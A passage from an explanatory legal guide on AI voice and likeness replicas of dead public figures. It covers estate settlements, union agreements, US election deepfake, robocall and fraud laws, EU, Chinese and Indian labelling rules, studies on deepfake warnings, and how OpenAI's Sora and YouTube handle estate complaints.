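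The case settled that April. The makers agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's permission. The parties did not disclose whether the settlement included a payment. It is evidence of what an estate can obtain by suing, but it sets no precedent because no court decided whether the special was lawful comedy. Under AB 1836, which California passed later that year, the makers of a similar special could still argue that it was satire or comment.

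The estate of Tupac Shakur, a rapper who died in 1996, got a song using an AI version of his voice taken down without suing. Drake had posted the song, which attacked another rapper, Kendrick Lamar, on social media in April 2024. The estate's lawyer threatened to sue unless Drake removed it within a day, and he soon did. It probably helped that Drake was easy to identify and had a commercial reputation to protect, since an anonymous uploader might have ignored the threat.

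Shakur's estate said it would never have approved Drake's use of Shakur's voice to attack Kendrick Lamar, partly because Lamar was a friend of the estate. That friendship is little evidence of what Shakur himself would have thought, since Lamar was nine when Shakur died. The estate might have agreed to the same use of Shakur's voice if Drake had attacked someone it disliked.

### Where the union agreements stop

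SAG-AFTRA also has an agreement with record companies, the Sound Recordings Code. The version covering 2021 to 2026 requires clear consent and minimum pay before a label releases a recording with a replica of an artist's voice. An estate should not assume the code treats dead artists the way the film contract does, and should check with the union whether a new version has replaced it. Drake posted his song himself instead of releasing it through a label, so the code may not have helped Shakur's estate.

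These agreements bind only employers that have accepted them. An actors' union cannot bring a grievance against a campaign volunteer, an anonymous uploader or a ministry that clones its founder's voice on an office computer. The family would have to use state law, another country's law or a platform's rules.

Even when an employer has signed, the film and video game agreements require no consent for some uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire, docudrama and historical or biographical work. A studio could therefore use a replica of a dead president in a historical drama without breaking its union contract, though it would still need to check state law.

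Suppose an advertising agency that has signed the commercials contract uses a replica of a dead senator to sell gold coins. The contract covers replicas that would make the person a principal performer in the commercial, and a senator speaking on camera might qualify. But its definition of a replica assumes that the person was already a performer. If the senator had never acted, the contract might not apply, so the family would do better to rely on state publicity law.

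A British family also has to start with the performer's own contract. In 2026, the UK actors' union Equity was still pressing for an enforced industry standard on consent and pay, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The previous December, Equity's members had voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning in a ballot to test support for industrial action.

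### Consent for a dead preacher or president

Audiences know that actors speak other people's lines, so when a replica of Kilmer plays a character, nobody takes the script for his beliefs. But followers take the words of a sermon or campaign speech as the speaker's own. Carlin's case was closer to a speech than Kilmer's was, because Carlin wrote his own routines and people listened to them for his opinions.

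The people who manage an estate can license a dead leader's voice, but they cannot know what the leader would have said about a dispute that arose later. Charlie Kirk's heirs could have given permission to the churches that used his voice, but a chatbot would still have written the words.

Heirs may also stand to gain from the words they approve, as M.K. Stalin did when his party showed a replica of his father praising him. Letting a dead founder's party or church decide instead would not solve the problem, because its leaders may want the founder's support in their own disputes.

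Valid consent for an authority figure should therefore include more than a right holder's signature:

- **The leader's instructions.** A will or other signed document should say whether anyone may make a replica, and whether it may endorse candidates or take sides in religious disputes.
- **A sourced script.** The licence should contain every word and identify what the leader actually said or wrote. Anything new should carry the name of its living author.
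- **A declaration of interest.** The people who sign should disclose any fee, office or political benefit they expect to receive.
- **An outside reader.** A historian or archivist with no stake in the message should compare the script with the leader's record.
- **A spoken disclosure.** The recording itself should state that the voice is artificial and who wrote the words.

No American statute or union agreement described here requires all of this, and it would be excessive for a new love song in a dead singer's voice. It would also slow down a campaign team that wanted a video of a dead leader within days, but a team in that much of a hurry is the most likely to skip checking whether the leader would have agreed.

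Leaders can decide while they are alive whether to allow an AI replica of themselves. ElderLawAnswers recommends a specific instruction in a will or trust that grants or refuses permission. It also suggests appointing a digital executor with the power to manage, pause or delete a replica, which could prevent a fight between the leader's children. These instructions may not stop a relative from making a private replica. A preacher could go further and transfer the rights to his voice and likeness to a trust whose terms allow only readings of his published sermons.

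If a leader left no instructions, the most defensible replica is one that reads the leader's own words unchanged, such as an unrecorded letter. Even that can mislead if someone uses a letter from 1960 to settle an argument in 2026, so the recording should state when the words were written. Having the replica make a new endorsement is much harder to defend, even when every heir agrees. A family in California or New York that wants to be bound by the dead person's wishes, as German heirs are, has to write that limit into the licence.

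## Acting when no right holder can: election, fraud and labelling laws

Malcolm X's heirs have no claim under New York's postmortem statute, and a Californian bishop's right may end at his death if he leaves no qualifying relatives. A complainant can then turn to laws that protect the audience, which depend on whether someone misled voters, donors or buyers, or telephoned them without consent, and seldom on who owns the voice. The complainant may therefore be a voter or donor with no connection to the family.

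Apart from India's three-hour deadline, the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Law | Does it cover a dead speaker? | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| State election deepfake laws | Often not | Prosecutors, candidates and some officials | Days for an urgent court order, months for a prosecution |
| US robocall law | Yes | People who were called, state attorneys general, the Federal Communications Commission | Months or years |
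| US impersonation rule | Only if the fake poses as a government body or an organisation | The Federal Trade Commission | Months, or days for an emergency court order |
| US false endorsement law | Yes | An estate or business with a commercial interest | Weeks for a preliminary order |
| US fraud and charity law | Yes | Donors, attorneys general, prosecutors | Months or years |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the European Commission's view | National authorities, after a complaint from anyone with grounds | No deadline |
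| Chinese labelling rules | Yes | Internet regulators | No deadline |
| Indian labelling rules | Probably | Courts and government, through platforms | Three hours after an order |

### Whether election deepfake laws cover dead speakers

More than half the American states have passed laws against deceptive AI media in elections. Most of these laws target fakes of a living candidate saying something disgraceful. They apply poorly to a fake endorsement from a dead president, because he isn't running for office and his message helps a candidate instead of harming one.

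California's AB 2839 would not have covered him on either count. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes a ban on knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after it. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the material had to show a candidate, an elected official, an elections official or voting equipment. A fake of a candidate also had to be likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances.

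A fake in which a dead senator accuses a living candidate of taking bribes would probably not have been covered either, because the living candidate does and says nothing in it. Someone who dies too late to come off the ballot might still count as a candidate. Missouri elected Mel Carnahan to the US Senate in 2000, three weeks after he died in a plane crash.

Other states use wider definitions. Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show "a real person" doing something that did not happen. A dead president was a real person, so a video of an invented endorsement could qualify. But the maker must also have intended to deceive, which is hard to prove if the video is clearly labelled. The law does not cover audio.

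Minnesota's deepfake law covers both audio and video. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that a person commits a crime by knowingly sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention, if the aim is to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election. The statute refers to the speech or conduct of "an individual", who need not be a candidate but must not have consented. A prosecutor could argue that a dead leader cannot consent, so even an endorsement approved by the family is criminal. The defence would answer that courts read criminal statutes narrowly and that the legislature meant living people.

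In Minnesota, prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate whom the fake is likely to injure can ask a court to stop it. If the fake seems to show a dead leader endorsing a candidate, the leader's daughter cannot make that request, but the opposing candidate can, and would be the person to approach.

New York's milder law requires a disclosure on deceptive AI media in political communications. That duty isn't limited to fakes of candidates, so it could cover a fake of a dead governor. But only a candidate whose own voice or likeness appears can seek a court order under the law, so the governor's family could not.

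### The rulings against California's statutes

The case against California's laws arose from a video about a living politician. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, which he labelled a parody, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and on 17 September signed AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

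Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 within three weeks and struck it down on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes to protect elections. But the law restricted speech because of its content, so the state had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it failed to. Mendez preferred fact-checking and counter-speech. He thought requiring disclaimers on satire would "kill the joke", and he found the law's idea of harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" too vague.

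He also objected that the law let any recipient of a deceptive video sue for damages, whether or not it had injured them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained that the law was not simply a fraud law, because fraud requires reliance and actual injury. A donor who sent money can show both, but a deceived voter usually has no injury beyond the deception, so the objection is awkward for anyone who wants audiences to be able to sue over false voices of the dead.

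AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which the judge called viewpoint discrimination. A law against faked endorsements by dead leaders would have to cover fakes that help a candidate as well. That would remove the viewpoint discrimination but restrict more political speech, and the judge's other objections would remain.

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. Judge Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He found that Section 230 overrode the state law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists nothing after the opposing brief of 11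 March, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled since.

A trial judge's decision does not bind judges in other states, and Minnesota's law has so far survived a challenge by Elon Musk's company X. A federal judge held on 2 December 2025 that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim. X's First Amendment claim is pending but on hold, according to FindLaw. Anyone relying on a state election law should check that no court has since blocked it, and should have a second claim ready.

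### Robocalls in a dead leader's voice

American law is much clearer about phone calls. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed or there is an emergency. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, confirmed that "artificial" includes voices cloned with AI. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the statute, but a judge would find it hard to rule that a cloned voice is not artificial.

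A caller who uses a cloned voice to ring a mobile needs the listener's consent, regardless of whose voice it is or whether that person is alive. A dead president's children therefore cannot authorise a political party to ring voters' mobiles in his voice. The message must also begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. Political and charitable callers can make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

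Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. One voter has little reason to hire a lawyer for $500, but a class action by 10,000 voters could claim $5 million, which should worry any campaign planning to call voters using a dead leader's voice.

The best-known case concerned a living president. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. That September, the FCC finalised a $6 million fine against Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, for disguising the number they came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The fine may deter other consultants, but it came too late to help anyone who had stayed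 at home because of the calls.

The statute does not cover a video on social media. It also leaves out an impersonator who speaks live on the line.

### False endorsement when no postmortem right exists

The claim that survived Bob Marley's death rested on the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. The Act forbids uses likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsored or approved goods, services or commercial activities, and it does not depend on the dead person's domicile. An estate that has lost its right of publicity may therefore still have a claim.

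Three years after Marilyn Monroe's successors lost in the Ninth Circuit, a federal judge in New York let her estate pursue a false-endorsement claim over merchandise. The judge reasoned that such a claim differs from a right of publicity because the estate must prove that buyers were confused.

Proving confusion can be difficult when the person has been dead for decades. The daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth lost a case in 1990 over a calendar that included photographs of him, because the judges thought no sensible buyer would infer that he had sponsored it. A replica that speaks gives an estate a better argument. If a cloned preacher recommends a brand of vitamins, viewers may well assume that his family or ministry approved the advertisement, even if they know he is dead.

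Political messages fit the statute less well. A federal appeals court in New York held in 1997 that organising a political movement can count as a service, so an estate could argue that a party falsely claimed a dead president's backing. But other courts have demanded a closer connection to commerce, and the estate must show an injury to its own commercial interests. A foundation that sells the president's books and licenses his speeches might be able to show such an injury, but a widow who sells nothing probably could not. An estate with a strong case can ask for a preliminary order within days of finding the replica. Since 2020 the statute has presumed that a claimant who is likely to win would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

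### False appeals for money

If strangers use a dead preacher's cloned voice or likeness to ask for donations and keep the money, the donors are victims of ordinary fraud. A donor who sues has to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important, meant the donor to rely on it, and caused a loss when the donor did. The preacher's death doesn't prevent the suit, because the donor is the injured party. It may help the donor prove the statement was false, since any caption that dates the appeal after the death must be false.

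Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which carries up to twenty years in prison. State attorneys general police charitable fundraising and can ask a court to freeze accounts. The First Amendment gives little protection to fundraisers who mislead donors. In 2003 the Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois pursue fundraisers who kept 85% of donations and had allegedly misled donors about how much would go to charity.

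Fraud is harder to prove when a real ministry clones its own founder and spends the gifts as promised. Donors would then have to show that they gave because they believed the founder had recorded the appeal himself. Fraud law still applies to churches, but many states excuse them from registering as charities, which leaves regulators with less information about their fundraising.

Religion further complicates fraud cases, because the Supreme Court held in 1944 that a jury may not decide whether religious beliefs are true. The case concerned mail-fraud charges against the widow and son of Guy Ballard, the founder of the "I AM" movement, who had claimed to be a divine messenger with healing powers. A ministry could try to rely on this decision by saying that its dead founder's spirit speaks through the software. The decision would not protect a caption such as "recorded in 2015", because a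 jury can check whether the recording was made then.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024. It forbids posing as a government body, an official or a business, or claiming a false connection with one, according to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*. The rule's definition of a business includes nonprofits that provide goods or services, as many ministries do. Strangers who use a dead preacher's cloned voice to collect money in his ministry's name are probably breaking the rule, but it may not apply if they claim to speak only for the preacher himself.

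Extending the FTC's impersonation rule to cover individuals could close that gap. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed a ban on impersonating individuals and on supplying goods or services to impersonators. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* links the proposal to impersonation of "both real and fictitious individuals". A ban on impersonating fictitious people would presumably also cover impersonating dead ones. The FTC announced an informal hearing in December 2024 but does not seem to have adopted a final rule since.

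Only the FTC can enforce the rule, and it chooses its cases. A court can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation and order refunds. A separate federal law forbids anyone to raise money by fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed that this law applies to fraud committed with AI, so it could cover an appeal that uses a dead president's voice to raise money for a party without its authorisation.

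Donors should first call their bank or card company, which may be able to stop a payment long before any agency opens a case. The ministry can help by publishing a warning with its real payment details.

### The European Union's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required many people who make replicas of the dead to disclose that the replicas are artificial, though the Act does not forbid making them. The Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content, made or altered with AI, that looks or sounds like "existing persons" or other existing things, such as places or events, and that people would wrongly take for genuine or true. A literal reading of "existing persons" excludes the dead.

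The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject that reading. They interpret "existing" to include anyone who exists, could plausibly exist or "could have plausibly existed in reality". They also treat "digital replicas of real or deceased actors" as likely to give a false appearance of authenticity, and list a film with replicas of "dead actors or other persons" as an example of a deep fake. For authority figures, the most important words are "other persons", because they show that the Commission did not mean only performers. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

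Whether content counts as a deep fake depends on how it would appear to the audience its maker could foresee, including children and older people who know less about AI. The maker need not have meant to deceive. The Commission counts a replica of a dead film star as a deep fake, even though cinema audiences know the star has died. This weakens the case of a party who might argue that nobody could take a 2026 speech by a chancellor who died in 1992 for a real one.

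The duty falls on a "deployer", a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A party that clones its founder is a deployer, and so is an advertising agency. Two exclusions leave large gaps:

- **Private individuals.** Someone who makes a deep fake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. A person who regularly earns money from such posts does.
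- **People who only pass it on.** Platforms and broadcasters that merely distribute someone else's deep fake are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to keep any label in place.

Suppose a hobbyist made a clip like the one of Charlie Kirk's cloned voice, and it spread from TikTok to churches in Germany today. Article 50 would not require the hobbyist or the churches to label it, though it would require a church to label such a clip if the church had made it.

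A label has to be clear and distinguishable the first time a person sees or hears the content. If viewers are likely to join partway through, a notice at the start is not enough. Jayalalithaa's message thanks "this technology", which might be too vague to meet this standard.

Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose a deep fake, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission interprets this category strictly, and when a work is both informative and creative, it gives priority to the informative side. A historical drama with a deep fake of a president could therefore use a discreet notice, but a campaign film could not easily do so because its purpose is to tell people how to vote.

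Companies that provide AI tools have a separate duty to embed a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce. Tools on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, even if they are still circulating.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the labelling duty, and any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. This complaint right is the broadest of any law considered here, since it is open to historians and rival parties as well as relatives. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the lower of the two limits applies. But the authorities have no deadline for a decision, so a complaint made a week before an election is unlikely to be decided before the vote. Labelling also does not make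 a replica lawful, and a German family can still sue over one that is correctly labelled.

### Labels in China and India

China and India make platforms responsible for more of the work. Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2025 require a label that people can see or hear, as well as a hidden one in the file's data. Users must declare any AI-made content they post, and platforms must check for the hidden label and add a visible warning if they find it or detect other signs of AI. The rules cover AI-made content regardless of who appears in it, including dead singers and revolutionary heroes.

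For audio, the Chinese standard accepts either a spoken notice or a pattern of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). Few mourners listening to a synthetic version of a dead preacher's voice would understand the tones.

India's rules for online platforms, as amended in February 2026, require a prominent label on synthetic audio and video that looks or sounds real and shows an individual or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. This wording does not exclude the dead. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. Platforms must also remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36.

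Before the 2025 Bihar state election, India's Election Commission told parties to put a label covering at least 10% of the visible area on AI-made images and video, to label audio within the first 10% of the clip, and to remove deceptive material within three hours of learning about it. Under such instructions, a party could still show a dead leader endorsing its candidate if it labelled the material, but a line like Jayalalithaa's would not be enough on its own.

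India's three-hour deadline for removing content is far shorter than any in Europe or the United States, and might stop a false endorsement before polling day. But a government with that power can also use it against a fair joke about its own dead founder, leaving little time for anyone to object.

### Whether a label stops a fake from working

Experiments suggest that many people do not disregard a video they know is fake, contrary to the assumption behind labelling laws. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fictional official admitting to a bribe or, in the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read a generic warning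 that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group heard the official's confession with the incriminating words drowned out by a slot machine.

The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Participants | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, official | 175 | Not tested | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
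| 2, official | 275 | 86% | 62% | 47% | 10% |
| 3, influencer | 223 | 88% | Not tested | 56% | Not tested |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half the people who read it still relied on the video. Among participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still used it to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain this reliance.

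A wrong label also did damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video of the official, the share of people who found him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A party embarrassed by a real recording of its dead founder could exploit this by calling the recording a deepfake. The generic warning did similar harm, making people doubt the confession without making them any more likely to identify the video as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings at all.

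These results are limited because the groups who saw a deepfake had only 34 to 75 people each, and the official and influencer were fictional. Participants may have treated the confession as a clue in a story, because they had no other evidence.

A larger study with a different design reached the same conclusion. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove the video's effect. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the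 unflattering introduction together only halved the video's influence.

The warning had a larger effect when the witness seemed highly credible, which is mildly encouraging for the use of warnings against fakes of revered leaders. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that warnings might work better when a fake contradicts what a well-known person said or did. If so, a warning would help much more against a clone of a pacifist preacher calling for war than against one who repeats his usual themes and then recommends a candidate.

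Some of the damage may be temporary. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad impression had largely faded by the end of the week, but that may be too late for a candidate if the video appears just before an election.

None of these experiments used a dead speaker or an endorsement. A confession is either true or false, so a viewer who learns that it is fake has a reason to disregard it. Followers have less reason to disregard a dead leader's endorsement once they know it is fake, as the applause at Prestonwood for Kirk's openly artificial voice suggests. A party can therefore label a fake endorsement from its dead founder as the EU requires and still keep much of the benefit. This is a good argument for the NO FAKES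 Act's rule that a label is no defence.

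## Getting a replica blocked or taken down by AI companies and platforms

Labeling a replica leaves much of its effect in place, so most families will want it removed. A company can do this under its own rules without determining where the dead person lived or whether any right to their voice or likeness survived their death. It can also refuse, and the family may then have no legal claim.

The company that runs an AI generator can stop people from making new replicas with it, and a platform can remove copies already posted there. A family often needs help from both, as the heirs of Martin Luther King Jr. found in October 2025.

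### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Living users could record themselves and decide who else could put them in videos, a feature OpenAI called a "cameo". The company had promised to block depictions of public figures, but Futurism reported that the promise left out the dead. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that people downloaded the app a million times in under five days, even though it was invite-only.

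Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Others made videos of John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Princess Diana. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) mentions Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair.

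Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". Bernice King, who runs the King Center, wrote "Please stop." George Carlin's daughter said she was getting daily emails about such videos. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, also objected, according to InsideHook's *Unfortunately, People Are Still Using AI to Resurrect Dead Celebrities*.

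In a small first concession, OpenAI told Axios that the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likenesses. It did not explain how recent a death had to be, so it was unclear whether the policy covered Martin Luther King Jr., who had died 57 years earlier.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King, Inc., which manages Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, announced that OpenAI had paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The statement dropped the earlier limit to "recently" deceased figures, so any estate could now ask OpenAI to block a likeness. OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but thought their families should have the final say.

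Bernice King disagreed that free speech was at stake in many of the videos. "They were foolishness," she wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). She added that her father had not been an elected official and that his image was not in the public domain. Kennedy was an elected official, so the first point would not help his family, but OpenAI's offer made no exception for politicians.

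The pause only stopped new videos. Directly beneath OpenAI's statement, someone posted a fake video of King swearing during his most famous speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Other estates did not know how to ask for the same treatment, and the A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* reported that there was no formal process. The offer also did not help dead leaders who had no family or estate to make the request.

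OpenAI at first expected copyright owners to opt out as well, but Futurism notes that it soon reversed that policy. For a time, fictional characters therefore had more protection on Sora than dead public figures did.

King's estate was unusually well placed to complain because it had a professional company, King's famous daughter speaking publicly, and a postmortem right that Georgia's highest court had recognised in 1982. The law professor Kristelia García told NPR, in a report carried by The Public's Radio, that a company may see "little legal downside" in waiting for complaints. A small church trying to protect its dead founder's likeness could not have put the same pressure on OpenAI.

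### What became of the opt-out

On 20 October OpenAI tightened its controls on voices and likenesses again, after the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his permission. It promised to answer complaints "expeditiously", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). In November the campaign group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 (Fortune, 2025).

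OpenAI closed Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used, so it was apparently not a response to replicas of dead people.

In October 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. If an estate opted out in 2025, its request may not carry over, so it would be sensible to write again before any relaunch and ask OpenAI to apply the request to all its image, voice and video tools.

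### What other companies' rules say about the dead

Few companies have a rule specifically about dead people. The YouTube row in the table describes the platform's rules in 2026. The other rows summarise policies published by the end of 2025, which companies can change without notice, so a complainant should check the current wording.

| Company | Most relevant rule | Route for a family or estate |
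|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic | Opt-out from Sora, until it closed |
| Google's AI tools | No deceptive impersonation of anyone, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure | No separate route in the policy |
| xAI | No violation of privacy or publicity rights | No separate route in the policy |
| ElevenLabs | No copying of a voice without consent or a legal right | Complaint to the company, or a licence through its marketplace |
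| YouTube | Removal of some realistic AI versions of an identifiable person | Privacy complaint by a close relative or legal representative |
| Meta | Labels on realistic AI media, and removal if they break another rule, such as the ban on scams | Ordinary reporting tools |
| TikTok | No AI-made endorsements by public figures | Ordinary reporting tools |
| X | Labels on deceptive media, or removal if serious harm is likely | Ordinary reporting tools; a separate rule covers pictures of a person's death |

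xAI's rule depends on the law, so it gives Malcolm X's heirs little to rely on if no publicity right survived him. Google's covers him expressly, but only against deception, and a user can comply by disclosing the impersonation. TikTok's ban on endorsements would be the most useful to a dead politician's family if the company applies it to the dead. Its 2023 guidelines also gave a historical figure in a history lesson as an example of acceptable synthetic media, which suggests that TikTok at least had dead people in mind.

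### Complaining to YouTube

YouTube has the clearest procedure. It normally requires people to file their own privacy complaints, but it lets a close family member or legal representative file one on behalf of someone who has died. YouTube's *Protecting your identity* says the company must verify the death, so a relative should have a death certificate and proof of the relationship ready.

Almost none of the issues that decide a lawsuit matter in this procedure. The relative does not have to own a postmortem right or show that the voice had commercial value. The rules apply worldwide, even where a video breaks no local privacy law. Malcolm X's daughters could therefore use them, although New York's postmortem statute does not cover him, and so could the children of a British prime minister.

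However, some owners of valuable rights may have trouble using YouTube's privacy complaint process. YouTube does not accept these complaints on behalf of a company, so a business that bought a dead singer's publicity rights would have to show that it is the singer's legal representative. A political party or church would need the same authority, or a relative willing to sign. YouTube's term "close family member" is also vague. A bishop's sister might qualify, but YouTube could be less willing to accept a complaint about J. Jayalalithaa from her niece, Deepa Jayakumar.

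YouTube considers several questions before it removes an AI-made video:

- whether the video is realistic and the person is uniquely identifiable;
- whether the uploader disclosed that it was altered or synthetic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public interest value;
- whether it shows a public figure in sensitive behaviour, such as crime, violence or endorsing a product or candidate.

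The last question is especially helpful to the families of authority figures. A video of a dead president backing a candidate raises the concern YouTube lists, even though a political campaign can probably use his likeness without permission in California and New York. Whoever posted the video would answer that it was labelled and that political messages have public interest value. YouTube does not publish how it weighs the questions, and it reserves the final decision.

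A complaint should give the address of each video and the times when the dead person appears or speaks. It should also explain who the person is, because a reviewer in another country may not recognise a regional preacher. YouTube may give the uploader time to edit or delete the video before reviewing the complaint, which is another reason to save a copy before complaining.

Since August 2026, a complaint about someone's likeness on YouTube can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. Rijo (2026) explains in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that a representative can file one. The uploader can dispute it by arguing that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that AI did not make or alter it, or that the person does not appear in it. The consent category refers to permission from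 "the individual", so a film-maker with a licence from an estate may need to produce the licence and explain it.

YouTube promises not to give uploaders the names of people who file privacy complaints, but it has announced that a video's details page will show who filed a likeness claim. A relative who fears harassment from a leader's followers might prefer to have a lawyer file the claim.

### Why likeness detection leaves out the dead

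YouTube also offers a tool that looks for fakes of people who enrol. It could spare families a lot of searching, but a dead person cannot enrol because YouTube requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, which it uses to verify the person and to make the reference for matching.

The company has gradually opened the tool to more people. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of politicians and journalists, but would not say whether President Trump was among them (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). In April it admitted celebrities represented by talent agencies, even those without a YouTube channel (TheWrap, *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection Access to Celebs, Talent Agencies*). None of these groups includes estates.

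The tool matched only faces until September 2026. YouTube then added voices as a second check to make matching more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026).

On 4 December it began introducing a separate tool for singing voices, open to "artists and their representatives" (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). A dead singer's estate could reasonably ask to join as a representative, though the announcement does not mention dead artists. The estate of a preacher who did not sing would not have this option.

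The obstacle to including estates is mostly administrative. Software can build a reference likeness from archive film as well as from a selfie, and a platform could check probate papers instead of a passport. The platform would have to guard against impostors, because someone who falsely claimed to represent a dead president could see a list of videos about him and try to have the unflattering ones removed. That risk justifies checking estates carefully, but not excluding them altogether.

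### Licensed voices

Some companies now sell access to dead people's voices with their estates' permission. In 2024 ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, let users of its reading app hear text read in the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier. In November 2025 it opened a marketplace where businesses can ask to use a famous voice and the rights holder can accept or refuse. The voices included those of the poet Maya Angelou and the mathematician Alan Turing.

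A voice licence can have little connection to the person's actual voice, as in Turing's case. No recording of him is known to survive, so nobody can check whether a synthetic version sounds like him. He was also English, so there may be no right in his voice to license. A business may still prefer to pay for a licence to avoid a dispute and get a finished product.

A marketplace suits a film star better than a religious leader, because the rights holder can turn down an advertiser, but approving one doesn't include checking every sentence the voice will speak. A family that licenses a preacher's voice should ask for the script approval and deletion terms it would demand in any other contract. It should also ask whether the marketplace will search for unlicensed copies, since a company that sells a voice has a reason to protect it.

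### Blocking names and descriptions

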